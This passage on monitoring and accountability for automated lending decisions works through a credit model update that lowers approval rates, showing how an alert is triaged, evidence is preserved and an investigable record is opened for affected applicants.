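The lender could have software examine every case. For example, a language model could compare each recorded income with the applicant's bank statement and list the mismatches. This could work well, and it would find problems even when applicants never complain. But the rule for listing a case would itself be a trigger, with its own precision and recall, and the lender would still have to decide which cases a person should review.

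No log contains evidence that someone has to ask for, such as the decorator's tax return or a loan officer's reason for distrusting a payslip.

More complete monitoring also intrudes more on privacy. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring data to be detailed enough to trace what led to an incident, but they also want organisations to process as little sensitive data as possible, and they acknowledge that these aims conflict. Triggers ease the conflict a little, because the lender can delete most detailed material on schedule and keep it longer only where it has a reason.

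### Who is answerable for a rate?

An approval rate of 60% doesn't help the decorator, who wants to know why the lender got her income wrong and wants someone to correct it. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, requires an actor to explain its conduct to somebody who can question it. If the lender relied only on monitoring, its managers could truthfully tell her that the rate was within its normal range, and nobody would have to explain her refusal. Sidhu and colleagues consider automated detection necessary but not sufficient because it misses some incidents, but even monitoring that caught every incident would not explain the error in her case.

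People can be held answerable for a rate. A regulator can ask the lender to justify approving women less often than men with similar finances, a gap that no single file could establish. The lender can also make one manager responsible for each important rate and require her to explain every alert. But she can't tell an applicant from the rate alone whether his own refusal was fair.

Files can also direct blame at the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that belong to the designers or the organisation. A file on a mistaken refusal contains the loan officer's name and the time she confirmed it. It may not show that she had ninety seconds for each case, or that all her colleagues missed the same error. An investigator needs figures for the whole team to see whether the officer was careless or the job was impossible. The lender should therefore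 add those figures to any file that criticises a member of staff.

### How an alert becomes a record

Suppose a week after the new credit model goes live, an alert shows that the approval rate has fallen from 60% to 59%. Before anyone decides whether the change matters, software should save the evidence: the week's short records, both versions of the model, the threshold and the figures that exceeded it. It should also suspend any deletion of this evidence. Saving first requires little effort and protects the lender if the person on duty takes four days to reply.

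A named person must then decide what the alert means. Sidhu and colleagues describe this step, called triage, as separating false alarms from real incidents and assigning each incident a severity so that it reaches the right people. If the reviewer closes the alert, she should write down her reason, since the next alert may show that she was wrong. A log entry is enough if the alert turns out to be due to chance. If she can't explain the alert, or if the event behind it may have harmed someone, she should open an investigable record.

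The file needs more than a graph of the falling rate. The most useful next step is to run the week's 23,000 applications through the old version of the model. If the old version also approves 59%, the applicants have changed and the update didn't cause the drop. Suppose instead that it approves 300 people whom the new version refused, and refuses 70 whom the new version approved. The net difference of 230 accounts for the drop in approvals, but the update changed the result for 370 people.

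Those 300 refusals are not necessarily mistakes, because the new version may predict repayment better. But the lender now has a list of people instead of a percentage. A reviewer might read fifty of their files and notice that forty of the applicants rent from housing associations, a type of landlord for which the new version has no category, so it scores them as if they had no settled address. Each file would look reasonable alone, because an unsettled address is a plausible reason for a lower score.

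The lender should then open one joint record on the missing category and link every affected decision to it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving evidence of how many people an incident affected, how long it lasted and how severe the consequences were. The record should therefore cover all the tenants, including any the old version would also have refused. The lender can return to the old version while it repairs the new one, as long as it keeps a copy of the faulty version.

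An investigation should also change what the lender monitors. The lender could add the approval rate for housing association tenants and, because of the decorator's case, the rate for people whose statements cover less than a year. If either rate falls again, the alert should link to the existing file so that whoever receives it can start from what the last investigator found.
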